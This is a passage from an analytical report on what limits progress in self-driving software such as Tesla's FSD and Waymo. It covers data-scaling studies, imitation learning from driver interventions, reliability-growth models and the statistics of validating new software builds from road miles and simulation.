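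Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of choosing extra data for its content. They added examples of two scenario types in which their model did badly, while keeping the total at about 2 million demonstrations. For merging from a side road onto a main highway, raising the number of examples from 643 to 2,569 cut the error by 22.8 percent. For a lane change near a side road, raising the number from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the error by 32.9 percent.

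Under the paper's general power law, a 22.8 percent gain requires about four times as much data. Quadrupling the whole dataset would take 6 million more demonstrations, or about 45,000 hours. Performance in the merging scenario improved by the same amount with 1,926 more demonstrations, or about 14 hours at the average length. This also quadrupled the number of merging examples, so the gain seems to have depended on the number of relevant examples and hardly at all on the rest of the dataset.

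That result supports the idea of an outcome constraint, though collecting the useful data can still take a lot of driving. At a frequency of 643 in 2 million, a fleet would have to record all 45,000 hours to come across the 14 useful hours by chance. Selecting those hours saves nearly all the extra training compute, but it doesn't reduce the driving unless the company knows where to send its cars. Tesla's fleet easily drives that much, so searching and labelling the recordings is the likelier bottleneck for faults of this frequency. The gains were also measured in open-loop error, on two scenarios that the researchers chose because performance was poor, and a different pair might have improved less.

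In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how extra data changes what driving models represent internally. They trained an imitation model with 1.4 million parameters on between 100 and 80,000 scenes. They used linear probes, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations, to test whether those activations encoded where the surrounding vehicles were going. With more data the model became better at ignoring distant, irrelevant cars, but it didn't learn to pick out the dangerous ones in time. In scenes that ended in a collision, the probe found a clear signal around the other vehicle only in the last second or so.

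The model could often plan well once it had the right information. When Jeon and colleagues altered its internal prediction of another vehicle's movement, the planned path changed in 36 of 59 test cases, often to a safer one. This suggests that the weak point was predicting events that seldom appear in the recordings. More than 80 percent of the recorded trajectories were straight or otherwise unremarkable. The model had also learned a flawed pattern from the data, and drove worse when the researchers removed all the other vehicles, although an empty road should be easier.

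In simulation, Jeon and colleagues' model collided in 18 percent of scenes when trained on 100 scenes, 7 percent when trained on 10,000, and still 7 percent when trained on 80,000. A shortage of informative examples would produce a plateau like this, but so would a model that is too small. The researchers kept the model's size fixed at 1.4 million parameters, near the bottom of Waymo's range, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

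### When open-loop gains reach the road

Scaling curves would still be useful to a forecaster if lower open-loop error reliably meant better driving. The studies' results conflict on this. Baniodeh and colleagues let their models drive in 30-second simulations and found that failures declined with training compute along a curve much like the one for loss. They counted a scenario as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Waiting too long at a junction therefore counts as a failure, as a crash does, so the failure rate doesn't measure safety alone.

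In closed-loop tests on two highway scenarios with little traffic, Naumann and colleagues found that the distance their models drove before leaving the road rose until the dataset reached 256 hours, then stayed at around one kilometre while open-loop error kept falling. Neither a larger planning module nor altered training images helped. The researchers partly attribute the plateau to a lack of examples of recovery from small mistakes, and suggest adding some, but didn't test this. Differences between the simulator and real roads may also have contributed.

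In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily with data, while gains in safety and comfort slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Obedience to traffic rules improved unevenly. The researchers concluded that further safety gains may depend more on the mix of data than on the amount.

Waymo's result may be more encouraging because the team enlarged model and data together and kept a single simple architecture, whereas Naumann and colleagues mostly enlarged the data. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons between open-loop and closed-loop scores confused the effects of scale with those of design. That is a fair criticism of studies that ranked unrelated models, but it doesn't explain the Nvidia plateau, which appeared within one family of networks.

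The failure rates in all of these tests are also far higher than those of a deployed service. A model that leaves the road once per kilometre fails much more often than version 14 of FSD, which went roughly 1,950 miles (3,100 kilometres) between critical interventions according to the FSD Community Tracker. The 75 simulated scenarios in Alpamayo-R1 were deliberately hard, and its best model left the road in 11 percent of them. A curve that covers the improvement from one kilometre between failures to two doesn't show what it takes to go from 3,000 kilometres to 30,000. No public study covers that range, so the curves can't confirm or refute Musk's claim about what limits FSD.

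### The car's chip as the limit

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that driving models are limited by the size of model that can run in the car. Developers of language models can keep making their networks larger, while a driving network has to fit on one chip and use little energy. If he is right, neither a larger training cluster nor a better supply of interventions would help much, because the model would be too small to learn much more from either.

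Arithmetic supports part of this. A chip drawing 100 watts for ten hours uses one kilowatt-hour, about 2 percent of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery. At the same efficiency, ten times the computing would use 18 percent of the battery, and a thousand times would use 18 full batteries. Carmakers can therefore increase computing perhaps tenfold before they need more efficient chips, and hardware costs may stop them sooner.

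The car's chip also constrains driving models with billions of parameters today, because they have to respond quickly. The usual limit is 100 milliseconds for each decision, and Alpamayo-R1 needed 99 on a powerful Nvidia graphics processor. Writing out its reasoning in words took 70 of those milliseconds, and without the reasoning a decision took 29. Li and colleagues found their full model too slow for real-time control, so they attached a smaller module of 500 million parameters to choose the actions. That cut the delay from 118 to 74 milliseconds, but they measured it on an H200, which is a data-centre chip.

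Waymo's results make it a less convincing explanation for slow progress in general. The best driving models were so small for their training compute that Baniodeh and colleagues expect developers can improve the system in the car by scaling up data and training. They also tested whether extra computing when choosing a path could make up for a small network. Each model proposed between 8 and 1,024 paths for a scene, and software grouped these into six. With enough proposals, a small model matched a larger one that made fewer. Past a certain point, more proposals helped little, and the larger model gave better results for the same amount of computing.

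Sampling of this kind helps a developer whose chip lacks the memory for a larger network, but only if the chip has computing time to spare for the extra proposals. The crossover also means that the chip will eventually matter even for small models, once better results require a larger network.

How soon the car's chip becomes the limit depends on training compute. By Waymo's exponent, a developer with 30 times the training compute should train a model about 8.5 times larger. Tesla plans to have close to 30 times the electrical capacity for training that it had in October 2023, and version 15 of FSD is roughly ten times larger than earlier builds. The match could be a coincidence, but it shows how a chip that was adequate for one generation of model can become the limit for the next.

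Waymo's models also had an easier task because they received the positions of road users from a separate perception system. Tesla's network has to extract those positions from camera images, which takes additional parameters. A network of 118 million parameters may therefore be near the best size for Waymo's planning task but much too small for Tesla's.

Version 15 is evidence against a hard cap, since Tesla intends to run the larger model in its cars. It also suggests that Tesla considered the old size a handicap. The chip is therefore best treated as one of several limits on FSD, and that limit is probably changing over time. If the chip were the main limit, a larger model trained on the same data should need clearly fewer interventions in cars with a faster computer.

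## Counting the usable interventions as the driver improves

Scaling curves are weak evidence of how quickly a driving model loses its rare faults. Interventions are better evidence, but they become rarer as the model improves, which limits how fast a fleet can learn from them.

### Why a copying model needs correction

Recordings of careful drivers don't show how to get out of trouble, so a model that copies them can make small errors that lead to more errors. If it stops slightly too late beside a parked van, its next decision is more likely to be wrong too.

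*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much mistakes can compound in imitation learning. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and the model chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations its human teacher met. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the model would make about Tε of them. In the worst case it makes about T²ε, because one early mistake can spoil every decision that follows. A one-minute drive with five decisions a second has 300 decisions, so an error rate of one in 1,000 means an average of 0.3 mistakes if errors stay separate and as many as 90 if they compound.

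Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects the teacher's advice in the situations that the model itself gets into:

1. The human drives, and the software records each situation and the human's action.
2. A model trains to copy those actions.
3. The model drives, and the software records where it ends up, mistakes included.
4. The human supplies the action he would have taken in each of those situations.
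5. The software adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new model on the whole collection.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, and the researchers keep whichever model does best in validation.

In some versions, the human also makes a share of the decisions in step 3, and that share shrinks each round. The human's decisions stop a poor early model from filling the dataset with situations that a better model would never encounter.

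Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game where the kart can fall off a track floating in space. The human drove the first lap and the model drove the later ones, each of which added about 1,000 examples. A model trained only on the human's laps didn't improve with more of them, because the laps were so alike. The DAgger model almost never fell after five rounds, and never after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the model trained only on its teacher's play often got stuck against an obstacle. The teacher had always jumped before reaching obstacles, so the recordings had no examples of getting free.

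The kart's controller was a simple linear formula applied to a picture of 25 by 19 pixels, so the experiment is good evidence for the mechanism but little evidence of how large the benefit would be in a large driving network. DAgger's mathematical guarantee, that the number of mistakes stays roughly proportional to the length of the drive, holds only if the human could recover soon after any single mistake. A human could recover if the car drifted towards a kerb, but might not be able to if it had just pulled out in front of a lorry.

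Nobody can run DAgger exactly as designed on a public road, because a human would have to keep stating what he would do while a faulty model steered. In the practical substitute, learning from interventions, the model drives, a supervisor takes over when he thinks he must, and engineers train the model on what he does next. This provides less information than DAgger, which gets the right action for every situation the model reaches, including those where it was only slightly wrong. An intervention provides the right action only for the seconds after the takeover, and engineers know only that the supervisor disliked what was happening before then.

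### Customers as supervisors

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, argued in his newsletter Understanding AI that these lessons favour Waymo over Tesla, even though Tesla has far more cars. At the time, Waymo had driven about 22 million miles without a driver and Tesla had driven none. Waymo's safety drivers let the software continue until it starts to go wrong, then take over and write careful notes. Engineers can train the model to copy the recovery and avoid whatever it did just before the driver took over. Tesla's customers have no such routine, and some switch FSD off as they approach roadworks or a crash. The model then never attempts the difficult part, and Tesla records only a human driving.

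Lee also expects the noise to increase as the software improves. Suppose customers take over once every 10 miles for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a bathroom break or a bumped steering wheel. When the software makes a mistake every mile, about 90 percent of takeovers are responses to real mistakes. Once it makes a mistake only every 1,000 miles, 99 percent of takeovers are false alarms. The 10-mile figure is invented, but any fixed rate of irrelevant takeovers gives the same trend.

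Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, had replied to Lee that Tesla's software can learn from how the human handles the roadworks. Lee answered with the racing game, where watching an expert didn't teach the model how to recover from mistakes. He is right about recovery, but recordings of humans can still fill other gaps, as the extra merging examples did for Zheng and colleagues. Developers can also create some of the missing mistakes. Lee describes a 2019 paper in which Waymo researchers altered recordings of human driving so that the simulated car ran off the road or hit another vehicle, then trained a model to avoid doing so. He doubts that such methods are enough for situations where drivers must respond to each other, such as merging.

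Noise also costs Tesla less than Lee's percentages suggest. A false alarm doesn't erase a real fault, so what it costs is the work of sorting. That work does grow, however. Take a fleet that drives 10 million miles a day and produces a million false alarms, at Lee's rate of one every 10 miles. Suppose an automatic filter keeps every real fault and wrongly lets through 1 percent of the false alarms:

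| Miles per real fault | Real faults a day | False alarms let through | Share of remaining reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 2% |

A filter that works well today would be nearly useless after two tenfold improvements in the car. Liu and Feng (2022), in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, compare the difficulty to detecting a rare disease without missing cases or raising many false alarms. They define the curse of rarity as the combination of very rare dangerous events and an enormous variety of driving situations, and they consider it the root cause of the safety problem in self-driving cars.

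### From takeover to training example

Suppose a car running FSD meets an oncoming van on the narrow street and keeps going instead of pulling into the gap, so the driver brakes and steers into it herself. Several things have to go right before her action can improve the model.

She first has to correctly report why she intervened. Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes early revisions to the menu Tesla introduced for this in version 14.3.2. The menu first offered Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other. After owners complained, Tesla changed Other to Navigation within days, and by 1 May 2026 it had moved a smaller menu into the screen that asks for a voice memo. Drivers still couldn't dismiss the question at that point. The article's writer sometimes takes over to back into his parking space to charge the car. He usually presses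 Preference, so Tesla receives a complaint even though he has none.

The driver on the narrow street presses Critical. Reports in the other categories are mostly less useful for safety. A Comfort report may show a real fault, such as jerky braking, but fixing it won't necessarily reduce critical interventions. A Navigation report may reveal a fault in the map or the route, which more training of the driving model won't fix. Many Preference reports don't involve a fault. Because the Other option is gone, a driver with a different reason has to choose a wrong category.

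Next, engineers have to decide whether the car was at fault. It might have been about to pull in when the driver got nervous and took over. They can replay the scene in a simulator and let the model continue, though the answer depends on how realistically the simulated van behaves.

The report may also be a duplicate, because thousands of other cars can run into the same fault before Tesla releases a corrected build. At 20,000 interventions a day and an assumed six weeks between builds, 840,000 reports would arrive before the first correction reached customers. A hundred varied recordings of the narrow-street fault might be enough to train on, and the ten-thousandth would add almost nothing.

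Even when a fault is new and genuine, engineers need a correct action to train the model on. The driver braked late and hard, so her action is a good example of recovery but a poor example of how to approach the street. For the seconds before the takeover, a person could write a better action, or a planning program could work one out with hindsight. Only then can engineers add the recording to the training set, and they still have to check that the retrained model hasn't become worse somewhere else.

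The losses compound. If half of the critical reports show a real fault, a fifth of those are new, and engineers can label half of the new ones, then one report in 20 is usable. These shares are illustrative, since there are no public data on the real ones.

Some faults go unreported. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that imperfect supervision causes both false positives and false negatives in disengagement data, and concludes that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator. Missed faults probably increase as the car improves. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) expect better software to make drivers more trusting and less aware of the situation, and therefore less able to take over when they should. Recorded miles per intervention can then rise faster than the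 car's true reliability.

### The growth equation

Let M be the number of miles per intervention and F the number of miles the fleet drives in a day. The fleet produces F/M interventions a day. Suppose for now that all of them are usable and that each raises M by a constant fraction c, which means by cM miles. The daily gain is the number of interventions times the gain from each:

dM/dt = (F/M) × cM = cF

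M cancels out because a better car provides fewer lessons, but each lesson adds proportionally more miles to M. With a fixed fleet, M therefore rises by the same number of miles every day. After t days, it has grown from M₀ to M₀ + cFt. Since Ft is the total distance driven, M grows only linearly with distance.

Suppose a car starts at 500 miles per intervention, the fleet drives 10 million miles a day, and each tenfold gain takes one million usable interventions. Then c is the natural logarithm of 10 divided by one million, or about 0.0000023, and M rises by 23 miles a day.

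| Gain in miles per intervention | Interventions needed | Fleet miles needed | Time | Interventions a day at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 5,000 | 1 million | 2 billion | 195 days | 2,000 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 1 million | 20 billion | 5.4 years | 200 |
| 50,000 to 500,000 | 1 million | 195 billion | 54 years | 20 |

Each row requires the same number of interventions as the row before but ten times the miles. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, calls a similar pattern the "march of nines", because each further nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. Tesla's mileage counter implies more than 40 million miles a day, which would cut each step to a quarter of its length or less, and a growing fleet would shorten the later steps further. If interventions are what make miles useful, the equation also implies that the useful share falls as M rises, so Musk's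 one useful mile in 10,000 can't be a fixed share.

When only a share s of interventions is usable, the daily gain becomes scF. Doubling the usable share therefore helps as much as doubling how much the car learns from each intervention. A tenfold increase in either cuts the time each step takes to a tenth, so the car could make the second gain in the time the first one used to take.

The company's capacity matters while interventions arrive faster than it can use them. Suppose it has the staff and compute to process only 2,000 a day. The first tenfold gain then takes 500 days instead of 195, and M grows by the same percentage every day. In this simple model, the programme becomes outcome-constrained at 5,000 miles per intervention, when the fleet produces exactly 2,000 interventions a day. Beyond that point the fleet produces fewer, so extra processing capacity no longer helps, and M grows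 by a constant number of miles a day instead of a constant percentage.

### The same equation in software engineering

Software engineers have used this equation since the 1980s under the name of the Musa-Okumoto model, or logarithmic Poisson model. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, give the failure rate of a program as

λ = λ₀ / (λ₀θτ + 1)

where λ₀ is the failure rate at the start, τ is how long the program has run, and θ measures how sharply the failure rate drops with each repair. Inverting both sides gives the average time between failures:

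1/λ = 1/λ₀ + θτ

With miles in place of running time, 1/λ is M and θ is c, so this is the same straight line. In the model, some faults cause failures much more often than others. Testing exposes the frequent faults first, and each later repair reduces the failure rate by less.

Musa and Ackerman also describe a "basic" model, in which all faults are equally likely to cause a failure. Each repair then lowers the failure rate by the same absolute amount, and the program has a finite number of failures left. When few remain, each repair removes a large share of them, so the time between failures grows exponentially. If the first tenfold gain again takes a million interventions, it takes 128 days under the basic model, as does each later tenfold gain. The car would reach 500,000 miles per intervention in about 13 months, compared with 59 years under Musa-Okumoto.

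The choice between the two models thus matters more than any number in the example. Musa and Ackerman consider the logarithmic model particularly suitable when some situations arise far more often than others, as in driving, which is mostly plain lane keeping. Both models assume that the mix of situations stays the same, but Tesla keeps extending its robotaxi service to new hours, roads and weather. New conditions can bring new faults, so M can fall even while the driving model is learning.

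### Whether each correction keeps its value

Treating c as constant is an assumption, and there are good reasons to expect it to rise or fall. Liu and Feng's emphasis on the variety of driving situations suggests a decline. Early corrections address faults that occur on thousands of streets, while later ones address rare events, such as a mattress sliding off a trailer in the rain, and learning to avoid one may not help with the next. But c would rise if the model generalised well. For example, a single takeover near a fire engine would correct several faults if the model also learned from it to give way to police cars and ambulances.

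The usable share s could also rise. At 50,000 miles per intervention, the fleet in the example produces 8,400 interventions in six weeks instead of 840,000, and a smaller share of them are likely to be duplicates. But separating the usable interventions from false alarms also becomes harder, so the net effect on s is unclear.

Modest changes in c have large effects. The following table starts from the same value of c as before and lets it change smoothly as M grows:

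| Change in c with each tenfold gain in M | First tenfold gain | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 317 days | 17 years | 350 years |
| Stays constant | 195 days | 5.4 years | 54 years |
| Doubles | 124 days | 1.7 years | 8.5 years |

Even when c doubles with each tenfold gain, each gain takes five times as long as the previous one. For the gains to arrive at a steady pace, each correction would have to become ten times more valuable each time.

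The scaling curves suggest that c declines as the driver improves. If c were constant, equal numbers of corrections would produce equal percentage improvements. Under a power law, each equal percentage improvement requires multiplying the data by the same factor. If Zheng and colleagues' merging scenario followed a power law, a second gain as large as the first would take another 7,700 examples instead of 1,926. The power law may be too pessimistic here, because corrections collected where the current model fails should be worth more than extra demonstrations of a familiar scenario.

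Tesla's record allows a crude estimate. On the FSD Community Tracker, miles per critical intervention rose from 183 for the version 12.5 builds to about 1,950 in June 2026. Judging by the mileage counter, customers probably drove between 10 and 16 billion miles with FSD in that time. If M rose in a straight line, the tenfold gain took roughly 13 to 21 million critical interventions. The example's figure of one million usable interventions would fit this estimate if about one critical intervention in 13 to 21 was usable.

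That estimate assumes interventions caused the whole improvement, which is surely wrong. Tesla also enlarged and redesigned its model, and the tracker's figures jumped with new versions instead of climbing steadily. Gains that don't come from interventions are the most serious challenge to the growth equation. If larger models, simulation and better designs doubled M every year on their own, a tenfold gain would never take more than about 3.3 years, however rare interventions became. The schedule of 5.4 and 54 years applies only to a company that has run out of other ways to improve.

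### What California's records show

California requires companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver to report their disengagements and monthly mileage. The state counts a disengagement when the technology fails or the driver has to take over to operate the car safely. These records should therefore exclude takeovers for unrelated reasons, such as bathroom breaks, which makes them cleaner than data on takeovers by Tesla's customers.

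Zhao and colleagues fitted several reliability-growth models to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, they used every model to predict the distance to the next one. They then checked the models' calibration, meaning whether events given a 30 percent chance, for example, happened about 30 percent of the time. Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated of the models they show. The Goel-Okumoto model, which has the same formula as Musa and Ackerman's basic model, was too optimistic. It was still less accurate than the others late in the record, even after the researchers adjusted every model for its past errors.

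This is the best public support for near-linear growth, but it comes from one company. Waymo reported only monthly totals, so the researchers had to place the disengagements at random within each month. They advise against trusting any single model, because the one that has predicted best so far may not remain the best as more data come in.

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analysed four companies' data from December 2017 to November 2019. It compared Musa-Okumoto with two curves, Gompertz and Weibull, in which the total number of failures eventually levels off. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) estimated the monthly trend in the same data.

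| Company | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Best simple curve (Hong and colleagues) | Monthly change in disengagements per mile (Pan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 12,100 | Gompertz | 2.1% fall, indistinguishable from zero |
| Cruise | 154 | 8,300 | Gompertz | 7.0% fall |
| Pony AI | 43 | 4,400 | Weibull | 13.6% fall |
| Zoox | 58 | 1,700 | Musa-Okumoto | 0.8% rise, indistinguishable from zero |

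Musa-Okumoto's one win means little because the best fit for Zoox had θ at zero, which is a constant failure rate with no learning. Its losses also mean little, because the three curves fitted almost equally well for Waymo and a flexible curve with no fixed shape did much better than any of them. Hong and colleagues also measured progress by calendar date, with an adjustment for how much each car drove, instead of by total miles, so their fits don't directly test whether M grows in proportion to distance.

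These trends are uncertain. Pony AI's rapid improvement depends partly on a very high early disengagement rate from two cars that had hardly driven. In Hong and colleagues' fitted curve, Waymo's disengagement rate falls by about half in two years. Pan and colleagues found that Waymo's monthly counts varied twice as much as random arrivals would, so they widened the margin of error. The widened range runs from a 3.5-fold improvement over 24 months to an increase of more than a quarter in the disengagement rate.

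If Waymo's rate did halve, the growth equation doesn't plausibly explain why. If 224 disengagements were enough to double M, about 740 would raise it tenfold, compared with the one million in the example. Interventions by professional safety drivers may be more useful for training than those by customers, but hardly more than a thousand times as useful. Waymo was also testing in other states, and developers like it train on billions of simulated miles. Much of its progress probably came from sources other than the disengagements it reported in California, which again suggests that a developer with other ways to find faults can keep improving when interventions are scarce.

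A model that has predicted well may still be wrong about the newest software. Zhao and colleagues warn that an update can depart from the trend and sharply raise the failure rate, and that the fitted curve won't reflect the change until the next disengagement. For Waymo, their best estimate of the median distance to that disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

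## Counting the miles needed to show that a new model is better

Because interventions are rare, it is hard to show on the road that a new model is better. Musk gave this reason for calling validation the limit in the May 2024 post that Visconti reproduced. Simple statistics are enough to calculate how many miles such a test takes.

### A record without failures

Suppose a car drives n miles without a failure. If failures happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the probability of this result is e^(−rn). That probability falls to 5 percent when rn equals −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. Engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

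By this rule, the 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles that Tesla reported without a "notable" incident show only that such incidents happen less than once every 127,000 miles. To show that they happen less than once every 700,000 miles, the robotaxis would need to drive 2.1 million miles without one.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, does the same calculation for deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

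Driving without a failure only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 percent, a developer would need to observe 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. If a car is 20 percent safer than human drivers, the developer would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing this from deaths, or 161 million from reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone. They treated the human rate as exactly known, and noted that allowing for uncertainty in both rates would require even more miles.

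### Comparing two models

A comparison between two builds of the software has that extra uncertainty. Suppose engineers drive both models the same distance, and the old one has x interventions. A new model with 20 percent fewer has about 0.8x. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the counts then has a standard error of

√(1/x + 1/(0.8x)) = √(2.25/x)

On this scale, the true difference between the models is ln 0.8, or −0.223. To be significant at the 5 percent level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80 percent chance of reaching that threshold, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Setting 0.223 equal to 2.8 × √(2.25/x) gives

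x = 2.8² × 2.25 / 0.223² ≈ 355

If M is the old model's miles per intervention, each model has to drive about 355 × M miles. The times below assume 100 test drivers who each cover 200 miles a day.

| Old model's miles per intervention | Miles for each model | Time for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 183 (FSD version 12.5) | 65,000 | 3 days |
| 500 | 180,000 | 9 days |
| 1,950 (FSD version 14) | 690,000 | 5 weeks |
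| 50,000 | 18 million | 2.4 years |
| 700,000 | 250 million | 34 years |

Tesla's customers drive more than 40 million FSD miles a day. If half of them used each build, they could complete even the last test in under two weeks, but Tesla would first have to give them the unproven build. A staged release reduces that risk. At version 14's rate, 1 percent of the fleet would cover 690,000 miles in about two days, with drivers ready to take over. Validation therefore limits supervised FSD much less than it limits a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

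The number of miles needed also depends on the size of the improvement. Detecting a 50 percent reduction in interventions takes about 49 interventions from the old model, while detecting a 10 percent reduction takes about 1,500. If engineers only need to catch a build that is twice as bad, 25 are enough. If the old model already has a long record in customers' cars, engineers only have to drive the new one, for about 200 × M miles. This assumes that the test drivers use the same kinds of roads as the customers and take over for the same reasons.

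Real data are usually messier than the formula assumes. If half the recorded interventions are false alarms that occur equally often with both models, a 20 percent reduction in real faults reduces recorded interventions by only 10 percent, and the test takes about twice as many miles. Interventions may also cluster, as Waymo's disengagements in California did, and clustering that doubles the variance also doubles the miles needed.

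### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. With a gap that large, a fleet needs only about 2 million miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

A fleet has to drive much farther to show a difference in rarer types of crash. The table covers crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle. The last column, which isn't from Waymo, estimates how far a fleet with Waymo's observed crash rate would have to drive for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. The estimate treats the human crash rate as exactly known.

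| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Waymo's result | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 241 | 12 | 95% fewer | 4 million |
| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 | 100% fewer | 19 million |
| Lateral, such as a sideswipe | 23 | 3 | 87% fewer | 66 million |
| Front to rear | 57 | 34 | 41% fewer | 190 million |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 30 | 19 | Not significant | 440 million |
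| Head-on | 13 | 9 | Not significant | 1.5 billion |

The difference in secondary crashes is just short of statistical significance, because a count of 19 is compatible with a true average of up to about 30. Head-on crashes are rarer, and the difference is smaller. The cumulative total in Waymo (2026) was just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, Waymo would need roughly six more years to confirm the head-on result.

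Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only to a record with no deaths. Dividing the total by city also makes the test harder. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), Atlanta had too few miles for a comparison. The analysis published in June 2026 was the first to include it.

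Small early samples can suggest trends that aren't real. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles after 7.1 million miles (*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, 2024). That rate represents only about three crashes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.09 to 1.2. The current rate of 0.67 is within that range, so the apparent increase may be due to chance.

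Waymo made these comparisons itself, although it used public crash reports and peer-reviewed methods. It raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, rather than 82 percent fewer.

Even this record is too short to compare one software build with the next. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, detecting a 20 percent improvement would take about 530 million miles for each build. That is nearly twice what Waymo has driven with all its driverless builds. Waymo pools its software releases in the analysis because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. It approves new releases using a range of other tests with set acceptance criteria, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

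### What shortens the test

Engineers can count milder events that happen more often. If a car has 100 near misses for every intervention, they can collect 355 near misses in a hundredth of the distance needed to collect 355 interventions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) found that 6.1 million miles with trained operators were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two mildest classes of collision. Waymo used the rates of these collisions to track long-term improvement.

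This method assumes that mild and serious failures decline together. Waymo's results give some reason to doubt that. Its cars have 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear ones. A test based on close calls with the car behind could badly underestimate an improvement at intersections.

Engineers can also replay past failures in a simulator with the new model in control, which requires no new driving. Waymo similarly simulated fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the simulated crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

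Even with realistic simulated traffic, testing on the old model's failures favours the new model. Suppose two equally good models each fail at random in 1 percent of difficult merges. If engineers replay only the old model's failures, the new one will appear to fix 99 percent of them. They also need to replay scenes that the old model handled well, to check whether the new one fails there.

Targeted scenarios let engineers repeat a difficult situation, such as a merge, 1,000 times without waiting for it to occur. To turn the results into a failure rate for real driving, they have to know how often each situation arises and include all the important ones. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the side-road merge appeared in about one demonstration in 3,000, so a small loss in ordinary driving could outweigh a large gain on that merge.

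Accelerated simulation makes dangerous situations more common, then corrects the results to account for this. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues started with simulated traffic that behaved like recorded human drivers, then trained a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. In the basic highway test, training skipped 99.8 percent of the time steps because nothing critical happened in them.

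A crash in this traffic can't count as a full crash, because the traffic is far more dangerous than normal. Each one therefore gets a weight:

weight = P(x) / q(x)

P(x) is the probability of that sequence of traffic movements in normal driving, and q(x) is its probability in the altered traffic. If a sequence is 1,000 times more common in the simulator than on the road, a crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The sum of these weighted crashes divided by the number of tests gives the estimated crash rate in normal traffic.

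In the 400-metre highway test, the car crashed about once in 310 runs with altered traffic, compared with once in 6.3 million with normal traffic. After weighting, the estimated crash rates agreed within the test's precision. Measuring the rate to within 30 percent took an average of 91,000 runs with altered traffic, compared with 190 million with normal traffic. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on test tracks, and reached the same precision with 156 runs on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They estimated that normal traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on either track.

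A margin of 30 percent is too wide to detect a 20 percent improvement. In normal traffic, a 30 percent margin takes about 30 crashes and the two-model test takes 355, so engineers would need roughly 12 times as many accelerated runs for that test. That is about 1.1 million runs for each model, still far fewer than normal traffic would require.

The weights are correct only if the simulator includes every kind of crash and gives each a realistic probability. If human drivers cut in twice as often as the recordings suggest, the estimated rate of crashes caused by cutting in will be half the true rate. Feng and colleagues mainly varied road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, so no number of runs could have measured failures caused by heavy rain or a confusing sign. Comparing two models in the same simulator should cancel some of these errors, but it won't reveal faults in either model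 that the simulator can't produce.

### Slow releases or small gains

Slow validation delays releases, but if the company keeps training in the meantime, each release may combine several improvements and be noticeably better than the last. A shortage of usable training examples makes each release a smaller improvement but doesn't necessarily delay it.

The two limits can also occur together. If a shortage of examples cuts the gain per release from 20 percent to 10 percent, the road test takes about four times as many miles, so releases slow down too. Outsiders can therefore learn more from the size of the gains than from the release dates. When releases are far apart, large gains suggest that validation is the limit, but small gains could result from either limit.

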